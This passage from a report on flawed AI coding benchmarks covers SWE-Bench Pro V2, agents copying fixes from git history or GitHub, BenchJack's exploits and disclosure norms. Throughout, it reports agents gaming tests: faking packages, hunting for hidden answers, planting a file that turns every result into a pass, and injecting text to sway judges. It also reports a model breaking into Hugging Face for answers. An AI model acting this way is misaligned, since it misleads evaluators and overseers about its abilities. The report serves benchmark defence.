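Scale AI itself made the other repair, working with the AI company Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of all 731 tasks in which 391 were repaired and 89 discarded, leaving 642. AI agents flagged possible faults, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. When an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text alone.

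Most of the faults found in the task-by-task review made correct work fail and had nothing to do with shortcuts. Dan and colleagues classified 403 of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks as having faults of this kind, such as tests that check for something the instruction never mentions. Only 56 had faults that make a task too easy, and the rest had miscellaneous faults. The public discussion of SWE-Bench Pro had instead been largely about models getting credit they hadn't earned.

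For all tasks, V2 also removes the later git history from the images and lets the agent connect only to the model that runs it. When the agent finishes, the harness copies its changes into a fresh container and grades them there.

Dan and colleagues report two measurements of online copying, neither of which isolates the git history shortcut. During an early round of repairs, an unnamed frontier model solved 351 tasks on which it copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's flagged answers on BrowseComp held up similarly. In a later test on the 642 remaining tasks, with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25.

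Testing in a fresh container also exposes fake software packages. Some agents could not download a package they needed, so they made a fake one outside the code they were submitting. Their submissions passed in the container where they had worked but failed in the fresh one. A fake inside the submitted code would still go undetected there, so Dan and colleagues also inspect submissions for signs of one.

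Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on V2. V2's repairs to unfair tasks raised scores while its new restrictions lowered them, so comparing this result with an old SWE-Bench Pro score can't rule out an effect from the leaks. V2 also can't prevent a model from remembering a fix from its training data, since the projects and their fixes are older than the models.

### What agents did when the history was clean

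Agents can't find the repair in the later history once it is removed, but they may still look for it. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual after removing the later commits. They varied whether the agent had internet access and whether its prompt told it to construct the solution independently. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt, averaged over three runs.

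| Model | Usual prompt, internet on | Usual prompt, internet off | Added instruction, internet on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 75.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

The models scored 9 to 13 points lower with the internet switched off. On its own, this would be weak evidence of copying, because the agents also lost access to ordinary documentation. But scores fell to almost the same level when the internet was left on and the instruction was added, so most of the extra points probably came from looking up the answers.

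With the internet off and the usual prompt, judging models still found attempted shortcuts in 58.7% to 91.0% of runs. The judges were the same three models being tested, though people agreed with them about attempts in 87.8% of the Qwen runs they checked. Ludwig and colleagues also count writing code from memory of the original project, which most counts of git history use leave out. With the internet off, the judges thought 15% to 26% of all runs had passed with the help of a shortcut. Adding the instruction cut that to 7% or less, but no model's score fell by more than a tenth of a point, and two rose by about two points. Many of the shortcuts the judges called successful therefore probably weren't needed to pass.

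*Coding or Cheating?*, published in November 2026, rules out the possibility that the agents were just repeating what they had learned about well-known benchmarks. Gui took 20 tasks from a private collection, all based on the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg or the compiler project LLVM. The containers had no internet access and no later commits, and the agents could read files but not change them. Nine models each tried every task three times.

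Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. Typically an agent made an honest attempt, got stuck, and then searched the project's history. If that failed, it might search git's internal storage, and then the rest of the computer, for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. One DeepSeek model accurately described the flaw in issue 465 when it reasoned that benchmarks are often made by copying a project and reverting it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there.

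Some models made suspicious searches on far more tasks than others. On the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, Gui recorded such searches by MiniMax M3.1 Flash on nine. Gui recorded only one by Kimi K2.7, which looked through the installed packages during a task about a build failure, and considers that ordinary engineering. More models tended to make attempts on harder tasks. The environment contained nothing to find, so these attempts don't show whether any scores were inflated. Some of the categories are also broad enough to include innocent behaviour, such as listing the contents of a system folder.

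Gui argues that the behaviour is a "learned shortcut", which models acquired because their training environments leaked answers in the same way. This is plausible, since developers build many training tasks from public bug fixes by the same method as SWE-bench. But Gui did not train any models or compare models trained on clean and leaky tasks, so the study doesn't establish the cause.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline, did nothing suspicious on 19 of the tasks, and on the remaining task it only inspected installed packages for the same build failure. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the behaviour that people reported in 2025. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 results are a reason to doubt this, because Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own project in 25 of 642 runs when the network was open. Gui's containers had no network, and 60 runs are too few to rule out behaviour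 that occurs in about 4% of runs, since there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no cases.

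## Who should be told first, and should publication wait for a fix?

Kahn described the SWE-bench flaw in a public issue, where both the maintainers and anyone who wanted to misuse it could read about it. Computer security researchers normally follow a practice called coordinated disclosure, in which they first privately tell the people who can fix a flaw, then publish after an agreed delay. Whether benchmark researchers should do the same depends on who is harmed while a flaw is secret and who is harmed once it is public.

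### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure grew out of two older practices, which Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, call direct and full disclosure. In direct disclosure, the researcher told the affected party and nobody else. In full disclosure, the researcher published the flaw without telling the affected party. A vendor could ignore a private report for as long as it liked, while a sudden publication gave attackers a head start. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and usually goes like this:

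1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning whoever makes or maintains the product.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw and develops a fix, ideally letting the researcher check it.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date, if they have not done so already.
5. One or both of them publish an advisory, and users install the fix.

The main international standard, ISO/IEC 29147:2018, covers how an organisation should receive, review and manage reports, while ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers how vendors handle the flaws themselves. The best-known practical guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which also acts as a go-between for researchers and vendors. The newest official advice is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which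 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (separate from CAISI), wrote with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. It suggests acknowledging a report within a set time, such as two to three business days.

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the public learns of a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor fixes the flaw in that time, users get another 30 days to install the fix before the details come out (Willis, 2025). A publication deadline keeps the vendor from delaying forever and gives researchers a reason to be patient. In CERT/CC's experience, people who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act.

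These dates can move. CERT/CC is likely to publish sooner if it has evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. It tries to tell vendors its plans beforehand. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, if the vendor doesn't respond, the 45 days run from the first attempt at contact, and CERT/CC tries to warn companies that build on the product before it publishes.

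Security researchers call the period of secrecy an embargo, and a longer one is not always safer. CISA points out that attackers may find the flaw on their own, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

### Why benchmarks are different

The case for keeping a computer security flaw secret is that attackers can learn about it from the announcement, and users often can't protect themselves until there is a fix. Both reasons apply less to benchmarks.

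A benchmark flaw mostly harms people who rely on the scores, and they can protect themselves as soon as they hear about it. Even before the benchmark is fixed, someone choosing a model can give a doubtful score less weight, look at other tests or ask for the transcripts. Even a partial warning is useful. If people know that a flaw affects 15 tasks out of 500, they can work out that it can't have raised any score by more than three percentage points.

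Secrecy also does less to prevent misuse of benchmark shortcuts than of software flaws. An attacker has to know about a software flaw to exploit it, but an agent can come across a shortcut during an ordinary run without its developer knowing the shortcut exists. Each evaluation during an embargo can therefore add another inflated score. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD is coordinated vulnerability disclosure) calls evidence of exploitation "a strong indication to accelerate the disclosure timeline". Transcripts in which models take a shortcut unprompted are such evidence, so following security practice would often mean publishing the shortcut quickly.

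Publication can still do harm. A submitter might use the shortcut on purpose before the maintainers close it, and a model might pick up the description from its training data or from a web search during a run. If the report is wrong, it damages the maintainers and any company it names. But unlike the theft of medical records, most misuse of a shortcut can be undone, because maintainers can take down the score. Decisions people make based on a wrong score are harder to undo, which is a reason to warn them early.

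### Immediate, early or delayed publication

Opening a public issue immediately is best when waiting would protect almost nobody, either because models are already using the shortcut or because someone has already described it in public. Issue 465 met both conditions, since Kahn had examples from real runs and Epoch AI had written about the possibility two months earlier. Waiting offers only slightly more protection when the benchmark's code is open and the fix would reveal the flaw.

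Going public also reaches people the researcher doesn't know about. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, distinguish between telling a vendor about a new flaw and notifying the people who still run systems with a known one. Notification is often harder. In the campaigns they review, 57% of the problems were mitigated after researchers sent emails about Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, but at most 18% were mitigated in a 2016 campaign about other flaws. Those researchers could scan the internet for vulnerable machines, but nobody can scan for private copies of a benchmark, so a public notice may be the only warning their owners get.

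A short private notice makes more sense when the researcher could be wrong. The harness may already block the shortcut, or the maintainers may have meant to allow it, and they can often settle either point in a day. Private notice also makes sense when the shortcut is easy to use deliberately but no transcript shows a model finding it. If the leaderboard is taking submissions, the maintainers can pause it before the details come out.

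None of these standards sets a period for benchmarks. One or two weeks seems reasonable for a faulty task or grader. Even CERT/CC's 45 days, which it considers a tough deadline for a large organisation, would give several developers time to publish new scores on the flawed version. Some maintainers will need more time, especially if they are volunteers, and CISA recognises that expectations differ for open-source projects. But maintainers who can't repair a benchmark in two weeks can still confirm the problem and post a warning. It is therefore better to set a short deadline for the warning and a more flexible one for the technical details.

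A delay of months needs stronger reasons. It is easiest to defend when only a deliberate attacker could use the flaw, nobody appears to be doing so, and the repair takes substantial work. The same goes for a report that would expose secret test questions, because the maintainers may have to write new ones.

### The Chatbot Arena precedent

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and only then sees which models wrote them. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that someone could identify the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy, and so vote for or against a chosen model whenever it appeared. In a simulation based on real voting records, 696 votes were enough to move the second-ranked model into first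 place. An attacker would have had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast those votes, because the chosen model appeared only occasionally.

Four of the researchers contacted the Chatbot Arena team in August 2024. The two groups began meeting regularly, and the team shared a platform for simulating votes, so nobody had to cast false votes on the real site. Members of the team also proposed defences and became co-authors of the paper.

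The paper appeared in January 2025, about five months after the first contact. Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots and limits on how much one visitor could do, but the researchers published while it was still adding logins and another bot check. They thought publishing added little risk because another group had just raised similar concerns, and they wanted other voting-based leaderboards to adopt safeguards.

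A five-month delay was easier to justify here than it would have been for the git history flaw. Someone has to decide to rig a vote, since a model doesn't do it by accident while answering a question. Keeping the method private could therefore reduce the number of people able to use it.

The delay did have a downside, because for five months people kept reading the rankings without a warning from the researchers or the site. The Chatbot Arena team reported that it knew of no attempts at manipulation, but this is weak reassurance. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could easily evade one of their proposed detection methods by using the public rankings to vote like an ordinary visitor. The people who made the statement also had an interest in the site's reputation and were by then co-authors.

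Working this closely with maintainers gives a researcher better data and probably better fixes. But the researcher should agree on a publication date with them at the start and avoid signing away the right to publish. CISA advises vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against silent fixes, which repair a flaw without mentioning it in the release notes. Silent fixes are particularly bad for a benchmark because scores from before and after the fix would look comparable when they aren't.

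### Warning readers before the details are public

Google Project Zero has been testing a way to give early warning without helping attackers. Since July 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it has announced the vendor or project that received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It withholds the technical details. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with deadlines on 28 January 2027.

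Willis says the aim is to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier producing a fix and other companies building it into their own products. Benchmarks have the same gap. SWE-bench's maintainers repaired their images while other people kept using old copies, and an early notice would have given those people a reason to check their copies.

A notice about a benchmark should contain more than Project Zero's does. Willis hopes that the software industry no longer finds the mere existence of a flaw alarming. But a bare warning about a benchmark casts doubt on every score on the leaderboard, including those earned without the shortcut, and leaves readers with no idea how much to discount them. The notice should at least include the affected versions, whether the flaw raises or lowers scores, and an upper limit on the number of affected tasks. Some flaws will still be hard to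 keep secret. If anyone can download and inspect the tasks, a hint about where to look may be enough to reveal the flaw, and the researcher might as well publish the details.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, did something similar with its own results in October 2026. Its Jailbreak Benchmark measures how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce content it would normally refuse to produce. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) has a section on responsible disclosure. The section is mainly about what a benchmark's publisher should release and doesn't set out a procedure for outsiders who find a flaw in the benchmark, but some of its reasoning also applies to them.

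MLCommons argues that a benchmark differs from an ordinary flaw report because it publicly compares systems. Publishing the exact prompts could help attackers, and developers could train on them and raise their scores without making their models safer. MLCommons therefore published overall grades, pooled results, the scoring rules and the grader's measured error rates. It withheld the attack prompts and code, but authorised auditors and researchers can examine them under controlled conditions. Before publishing, it also circulated preliminary results to its working group and outside experts.

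MLCommons disclosed weaknesses in its own measurements without waiting to fix them. The automated grader's error rate was above target, and the benchmark had only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm. Maple and colleagues reported both problems straight away, but withheld each model's results for individual types of harm until a later version can give them with margins of error. A researcher who reports a shortcut should meet the same standard of accuracy. They can publish "this flaw exists in version 2" as soon as someone has reproduced it, but should wait for a sealed rerun before publishing "this company's score is inflated by six points".

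Outsiders can't check the secret prompts and grading code for shortcuts, so that job falls to MLCommons and the reviewers it authorises. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the implementations of the attacks.

### Flaws that threaten machines or accounts

Some benchmark flaws can harm people who never look at a score. A harness might let an agent's code escape its container and reach the computer running the test, or an image might contain a working password. The risk is plausible, since a model in one of AISI's tests tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. Attackers can use these flaws, and the people at risk may not be safe until there is a fix, so the usual private report and deadline for security flaws apply.

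The maintainers may not be the only people who need that report. If the weakness is in the container software, its vendor has to fix it, and many people who don't use the benchmark may be exposed. A researcher who can't reach the vendor, or has to deal with a dozen vendors, can ask CERT/CC to help, though it doesn't accept every case. A researcher who finds an exposed password or access key should tell its owner the same day, because the owner may be able to cancel it within minutes.

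CISA advises vendors to let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, and lists copying data, changing the system and sharing access with others among the activities a vendor may prohibit. A researcher who finds an access key should not try it to see what it opens. Researchers should test on their own copy of the benchmark wherever possible. Before testing on the maintainers' server, they should check whether the maintainers have a disclosure policy with a "safe harbor" clause, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy.

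Some flaws threaten both the machines running a benchmark and its scores. For example, an agent that can break out of its container may also be able to change its own score. In such cases, the researcher can report the security flaw privately and ask the maintainers to announce that scores from the affected version are unreliable, as long as the announcement doesn't point attackers to the weakness.

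### Whom to tell, and in what order

The maintainers should normally hear about the flaw first, or at the same time as everyone else, because they can confirm it, pause the leaderboard and repair the tasks. But they are rarely the only ones affected. Other benchmarks may have copied the same code, evaluators may run modified versions, and developers may have published scores that need checking.

A researcher's first list of people to tell will probably be too short. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos describe a flaw in Wi-Fi security that researchers first reported to at least six vendors, though the number eventually reached 84.

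People who report flaws in AI systems have a similar problem. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that researchers often didn't know where to send a report, and that the organisations receiving one rarely passed it on. The forms had little in common and ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients considered it critical to know whether the reporter had gone public or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question.

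FLARE-AI is an attempt at a single reporting form. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. The form then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of AI developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinators.

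The form requires six fields: who is reporting, which system has the flaw, what kind of flaw it is, a description, its impact and the date. Steps for reproducing the flaw, supporting evidence and plans for publication are optional. This is sensible for a form meant to attract as many reports as possible, including from ordinary users, but for a benchmark shortcut, maintainers most need the information in the optional fields.

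FLARE-AI accepts flaws of every kind, drawing on earlier work on flaw disclosure by Longpre and others (2025), but it defines a flaw by the effects of using an AI system. A model that reward hacks would fit that definition, but a grader that accepts empty answers is a fault in the test. Longpre and colleagues also don't include benchmark maintainers among the groups that receive reports. A researcher could use the form to reach several model developers at once, but would still have to contact the maintainers separately. There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and its designers leave that question to future research.

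If a report will name several developers, they should all get the same notice on the same day, with enough time to check their transcripts. A company that hears a week before its rivals can withdraw a doubtful score or prepare its explanation, while the others are caught off guard. CERT/CC gives advance information to trusted parties who can help with a solution, often including vendors whose own products are unaffected, but with benchmarks those parties may be competing for first place.

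### What to put in the first report

A good report lets the maintainers confirm the flaw without writing back for more information. CERT/CC's *Providing Useful Information in a Vulnerability Report* asks for the exact version of the product, how the researcher found the flaw, and code or instructions that demonstrate it. Elsewhere, CERT/CC adds the impact, a suggested fix if there is one, and any date on which the researcher plans to publish or give a talk. Its CERT/CC sample form also asks whom the researcher has already told and whether people are discussing the flaw in public. For a benchmark, this comes to seven items:

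- The exact version of the tasks, harness and images. "The latest version" will mean something else in a month.
- The affected tasks, listed individually if possible, with a note of how many the researcher checked.
- A reproduction on an unmodified harness, including the results for the reference solution and an empty submission. If the benchmark is public, these steps should go to the maintainers privately until the researcher has decided how much detail to release.
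- Any evidence that models have used the shortcut, with the relevant passages from transcripts. The researcher should keep attempts separate from shortcut passes, and should say so plainly if there is no evidence of use.
- A suggested fix, and whether honest solutions still pass with it in place.
- The planned publication date, and what would change it.
- Other benchmarks, evaluators and leaderboards known to use the same tasks or code, and which of them the researcher has contacted.

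The whole thing can be short. For an imaginary benchmark of 500 tasks, it might read:

> I checked all 500 tasks in version 1.2. In 15 of them (listed below), the agent can read a folder that contains the reference solution. On the unmodified harness, a submission copied from that folder passes all 15 tasks and an empty one fails them. I also read 200 successful transcripts from two models, and in four of them the agent opened the folder and submitted what it found. Removing the folder before the agent starts closes the shortcut, and the reference solutions still pass. On 12 March I plan to post a warning that names the version and the number of affected tasks, and on 26 March I plan to post the details. I will publish sooner if someone else does. At least two other leaderboards use the same images, and I have not contacted them yet. Would you prefer to contact them yourselves?

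## How much of the exploit should be published?

A public report can contain less detail than the private one. The details let other people check the claim, repair their own copies of the benchmark and look for the same flaw elsewhere, but they also make the exploit easier for submitters to copy and for models to learn. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published nearly everything, and its work is the best available case for weighing these benefits against the risks.

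### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026 the group described in blog posts how an AI agent had searched popular benchmarks for ways to score without doing the tasks. One post covered 13 benchmarks and another covered eight. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives the results for the eight. The agent didn't solve a single task, but it scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer).

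In May, Wang and colleagues published their paper on BenchJack, the auditing tool. They audited ten benchmarks, found 219 flaws and built an exploit for each benchmark. Nine of the exploits earned near-perfect scores. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed collection of 903 tasks, where the exploit worked on 300, all of them about databases.

BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where a tested agent's work reaches the grader. It then searches for known kinds of flaw, with help from ordinary code-scanning programs, and records which tasks each flaw affects. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point and keeps improving it. The agent isn't allowed to alter the benchmark beforehand or rely on anything a model couldn't see or do during a test.

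The search covers eight classes of flaw:

- **Isolation failure:** the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change what the grader uses.
- **Answers shipped with the test:** the agent can reach the solutions from where it works.
- **Remote code execution:** the grader runs text from the agent as if it were part of its own program.
- **Prompt injection:** an answer contains instructions that sway a judging model.
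- **Weak string matching:** the grader accepts any answer that contains the right words, whatever else is in it.
- **Evaluation logic gaps:** the grader skips a check, or treats an error as a pass.
- **Trusting untrusted output:** the grader believes a log or result file that the agent could have written.
- **Excessive permissions:** the agent has powers that the task doesn't require.

One flaw in SWE-bench Verified let BenchJack pass all 500 tasks. The harness restores the official test files before grading but leaves other files the agent has added. BenchJack submitted a file that the testing program loads automatically, and that file changed every result to a pass. Most of the 219 flaws affect either a single task or a whole benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of how badly any one benchmark is affected.

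Wang and colleagues released BenchJack openly and printed exploit code in the paper. They describe their patches as "merged or proposed" but don't say whom they told or when. There appears to be no public record of whether the maintainers heard about the flaws before the April posts.

That gap matters most for AgentBench, OSWorld and NetArena (a test of network management), because their exploits ran code on the grader's side. On AgentBench, the same route could have led to control of the host computer. These are security flaws as well as scoring flaws, so the usual private report and deadline should come before anyone publishes working code.

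### What a perfect exploit score does not show

None of these results measures inflation in any model's published score. BenchJack studied each benchmark's source code and was instructed to find a way around the tasks. In several exploits, a script supplied the replies instead of a model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown frontier models using these exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of them hard to construct. They cite other reports of spontaneous reward hacking, but those reports can't establish how often models exploit these flaws.

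An exploit's score also depends on how much work has gone into it. The April exploit scored 73% on OSWorld, and the May one passed all 369 tasks. The attack had probably improved, and the increase is not evidence that published OSWorld scores became less reliable.

Because the paper is so detailed, readers can find problems that they couldn't have noticed from its headline figures or a summary. WebArena tests the use of websites, and a language model judges the answers to some of its tasks. In the demonstration, the script that stood in for the agent's model also answered as the judge. A model taking the test normally wouldn't control its own judge, so this part of the perfect score doesn't show what a model could do. The paper also describes answers worded to sway the judge, which a model could write, but gives no count of the tasks that this method alone would win. Another problem is that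 the list of benchmarks gives Terminal-Bench 89 tasks, but the account of the exploit counts 241.

### Most of the patches failed

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, it found new exploits for every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited before patching | Tasks exploited by a new attack after patching |
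|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 (100%) | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 (99%) | 74 (99%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 (100%) | 228 (95%) |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | 79 (90%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 (100%) | 400 (80%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 (99%) | 3,487 (69%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 of 731 (100%) | 171 (23%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 (33%) | 135 (15%) |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 (100%) | 29 (8%) |
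| WebArena | 812 of 812 (100%) | 52 (6%) |

Only the patches for the last four benchmarks cut the exploitable share by more than half. Even for these, an average can hide large differences between projects. All 171 remaining SWE-Bench Pro exploits were in its three Python projects, where they covered about 64% of the tasks. The new attack did not work on any of the 465 tasks in the other projects.

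According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader read something produced outside the agent's control, for example in a separate container. On Terminal-Bench, the agent has full control of the container in which the tests later run, so if a patch blocks one way of interfering with the tests, the agent can use another. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs to patch.

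Repeating the cycle helped on the four benchmarks with sound designs. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit OSWorld or WebArena, and its exploit rate on the other two was below 10%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a different attacker would fail.

Some patches also seem to have blocked honest work. One OSWorld patch gives zero on any task where the expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine, so no agent can pass those tasks. On MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, a patch requires an entry to beat the gold-medal cutoff instead of matching it. In one competition the cutoff is a perfect score, so even an honest perfect entry would miss gold. Wang and colleagues count the exploit's failure to win gold there as a success for the patch. They report how often exploits worked on the patched versions but not how honest agents scored.

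These results weaken the case for withholding details "until there is a fix". Details published after the first patch may still help someone build a slightly different exploit, but waiting for a lasting patch could take years if the benchmark needs a new design. Maintainers who know their benchmark may write better patches than a coding agent did, but they could also make the same mistake and test a patch only against the exploit they received.

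It is better to set a date for publishing the exploit, as with the disclosures discussed earlier, and to attack the patched version again before then. If the new attack works, readers need to know that the patch failed, because the announcement of a fix will have led them to trust the scores again. The researcher can tell them this without releasing the code.

### Does secrecy protect a benchmark?

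Security experts have argued about secrecy since at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the lessons of that argument to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because the flaw remains even if nobody publishes an attack, and someone else can find it. Secrecy also prevents other designers from learning what to avoid.

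BenchJack strengthens this argument when a benchmark's code is public. A coding agent found the flaws and wrote the exploits with little human help, so keeping quiet only delays others for as long as a similar search takes.

But Hall and colleagues also describe a difficulty that they think has no good parallel in security. Publishing the details of a metric can make it less useful, because a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). This objection applies directly to benchmarks, since they are metrics.

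Kerckhoffs' principle, that an encryption system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, suggests a partial answer. A benchmark's unpublished questions and answers are like the key. They lose their value once people know them, so it is reasonable to keep them secret. The grading method is more like the system's design. If scores become meaningless once people know how the grader works, the grader needs to be fixed.

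The distinction is less clear for graders that can never be perfect, such as judging models. Publishing the exact wording that fools a judging model would give every submitter the same advantage. It is enough to describe the weakness and give the judge's measured error rate, as MLCommons did for its jailbreak benchmark.

CAISI wants benchmark developers to distribute solutions in a consistent, machine-readable form for use in transcript reviews. To keep those solutions out of training data and away from agents during tests, it suggests sharing them only on request or making them harder to collect automatically. CAISI also recommends publishing all transcripts or, if some tasks must stay secret, a representative subset. Evaluators who can't publish any can still describe how they set up the test and reviewed the results.

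Restricted storage is not completely safe either. According to *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that during a test, one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and taken a benchmark's answers.

### Could a write-up teach models to cheat?

A model might read about an exploit during a test or during training. There is good evidence for the first risk. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. An agent that does this could find a description of the flaw as easily as the answers. Blocking pages or switching off the internet reduces this risk, but doesn't help if the model already learned the exploit in training.

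The evidence about training is more tentative. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which models were trained on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it. This training could either increase or decrease the models' reward hacking.

*consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from that work that people should limit public discussion of threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or particularly catastrophic, but otherwise supports sharing openly. According to a summary posted beneath it, Anthropic used up to 150 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), so the effect may depend on the amount of text. A paper of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 3,000 times to match that.

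A paper about one benchmark is therefore unlikely to change a model's general tendency to cheat. A model might still remember a particular trick from far fewer copies than it would take to change that tendency, especially if people repost the code. Most benchmark shortcuts are neither novel nor catastrophic, so researchers could discuss them openly even by the forum post's standard. The risk is a better reason to leave out code that someone could paste into a submission than to avoid describing the flaw.

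### Four degrees of release

The most cautious option is to publish only a description of the affected version and tasks, the kind of flaw, and its effect on scores. Such a description can be very useful. Alongside BenchJack, Wang and colleagues published a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. It covers, for example, whether the grading code runs outside the agent's container and whether an empty response ever scores above zero. A maintainer can answer these questions without an exploit. But readers who have only a description must trust the researcher, and if the maintainers deny that the flaw can be exploited, nobody else can easily tell who is right.

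A proof on one task settles that dispute. The task should be one whose answer is already public, so that the proof reveals as little as possible. But one task can't show how many others have the flaw. Someone who saw the AgentBench exploit work on a database task might assume it worked on all 903 tasks, when it worked on 300. The researcher should therefore list the tasks they tested and report how many passed.

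Publishing the full code lets other people check the reported count and test whether a patch works. Wang and colleagues recognise that people could use BenchJack to cheat on leaderboards or attack the machines that host them. They think releasing it does more good than harm because benchmark designers can use it to find flaws first. Their argument is plausible for ordinary scoring flaws, once the maintainers have been notified. However, published code makes it easier to cheat on a few hard tasks, which would be more difficult to spot than a perfect score from using an exploit on every task.

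The Berkeley release has already helped at least one outsider build a useful tool. *BenchProbe* (bettyguo, 2026) checks a benchmark's source code for eight families of exploit from the Berkeley catalogue. In May 2026 it covered 15 benchmarks, including some that the BenchJack paper did not. Of its 120 verdicts, 21 were "vulnerable" and 14 were inconclusive. BenchProbe never runs the benchmark, so someone still has to reproduce the exploit to confirm a "vulnerable" verdict. Under its disclosure policy, maintainers get 90 days' private notice before a newly found exploit appears on its public list. Ninety days is longer than most scoring flaws need, but the policy shows that a researcher can publish a general method immediately and delay individual findings.

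The remaining option is to publish the conclusions and share the evidence on request. ZeroPath, a security company, does something close to this with CatastropheBench, a benchmark where a successful run may reveal a previously unknown flaw in real software. The company publishes the harness so others can inspect it and try to fool its scoring, but restricts successful transcripts and exploits. It argues that hiding the harness wouldn't stop anyone from running a capable agent against the same public software.

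Restricting access to the evidence makes sense when an exploit could damage real systems. For an ordinary shortcut, it gives the researcher too much control over who can check the claim, and a company whose score is in doubt may have to wait for access. Researchers who restrict access should say who can apply and how soon applicants will get an answer. They should also have at least one independent person reproduce the result before publication.

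For most benchmark shortcuts, a description, a list of the affected tasks and a demonstration on one of them are enough for the first public report. The maintainers should have the full code from the beginning, and other evaluators should be able to request it. After the agreed date, the researcher can publish the code unless it endangers machines or reveals secret answers. A password-protected archive, with the password on the download page, delays a human reader by a few seconds and keeps the code out of most automatically collected datasets.

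## How should a paper separate legitimate results from shortcut results?

Once a review of the transcripts has found shortcut passes, the researcher has to decide how to count them. Several methods are defensible, and they can give scores more than ten points apart from the same runs, so readers need to know which one the paper used.

### Four ways to calculate the score

Suppose an agent tries each of N tasks once. The grader accepts P of the attempts, and S of those P are shortcut passes. A reviewer can count S by reading only the passing attempts, as the judge does under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*. Suppose someone then closes the shortcut and reruns the agent on those S tasks, and it solves R of them legitimately.

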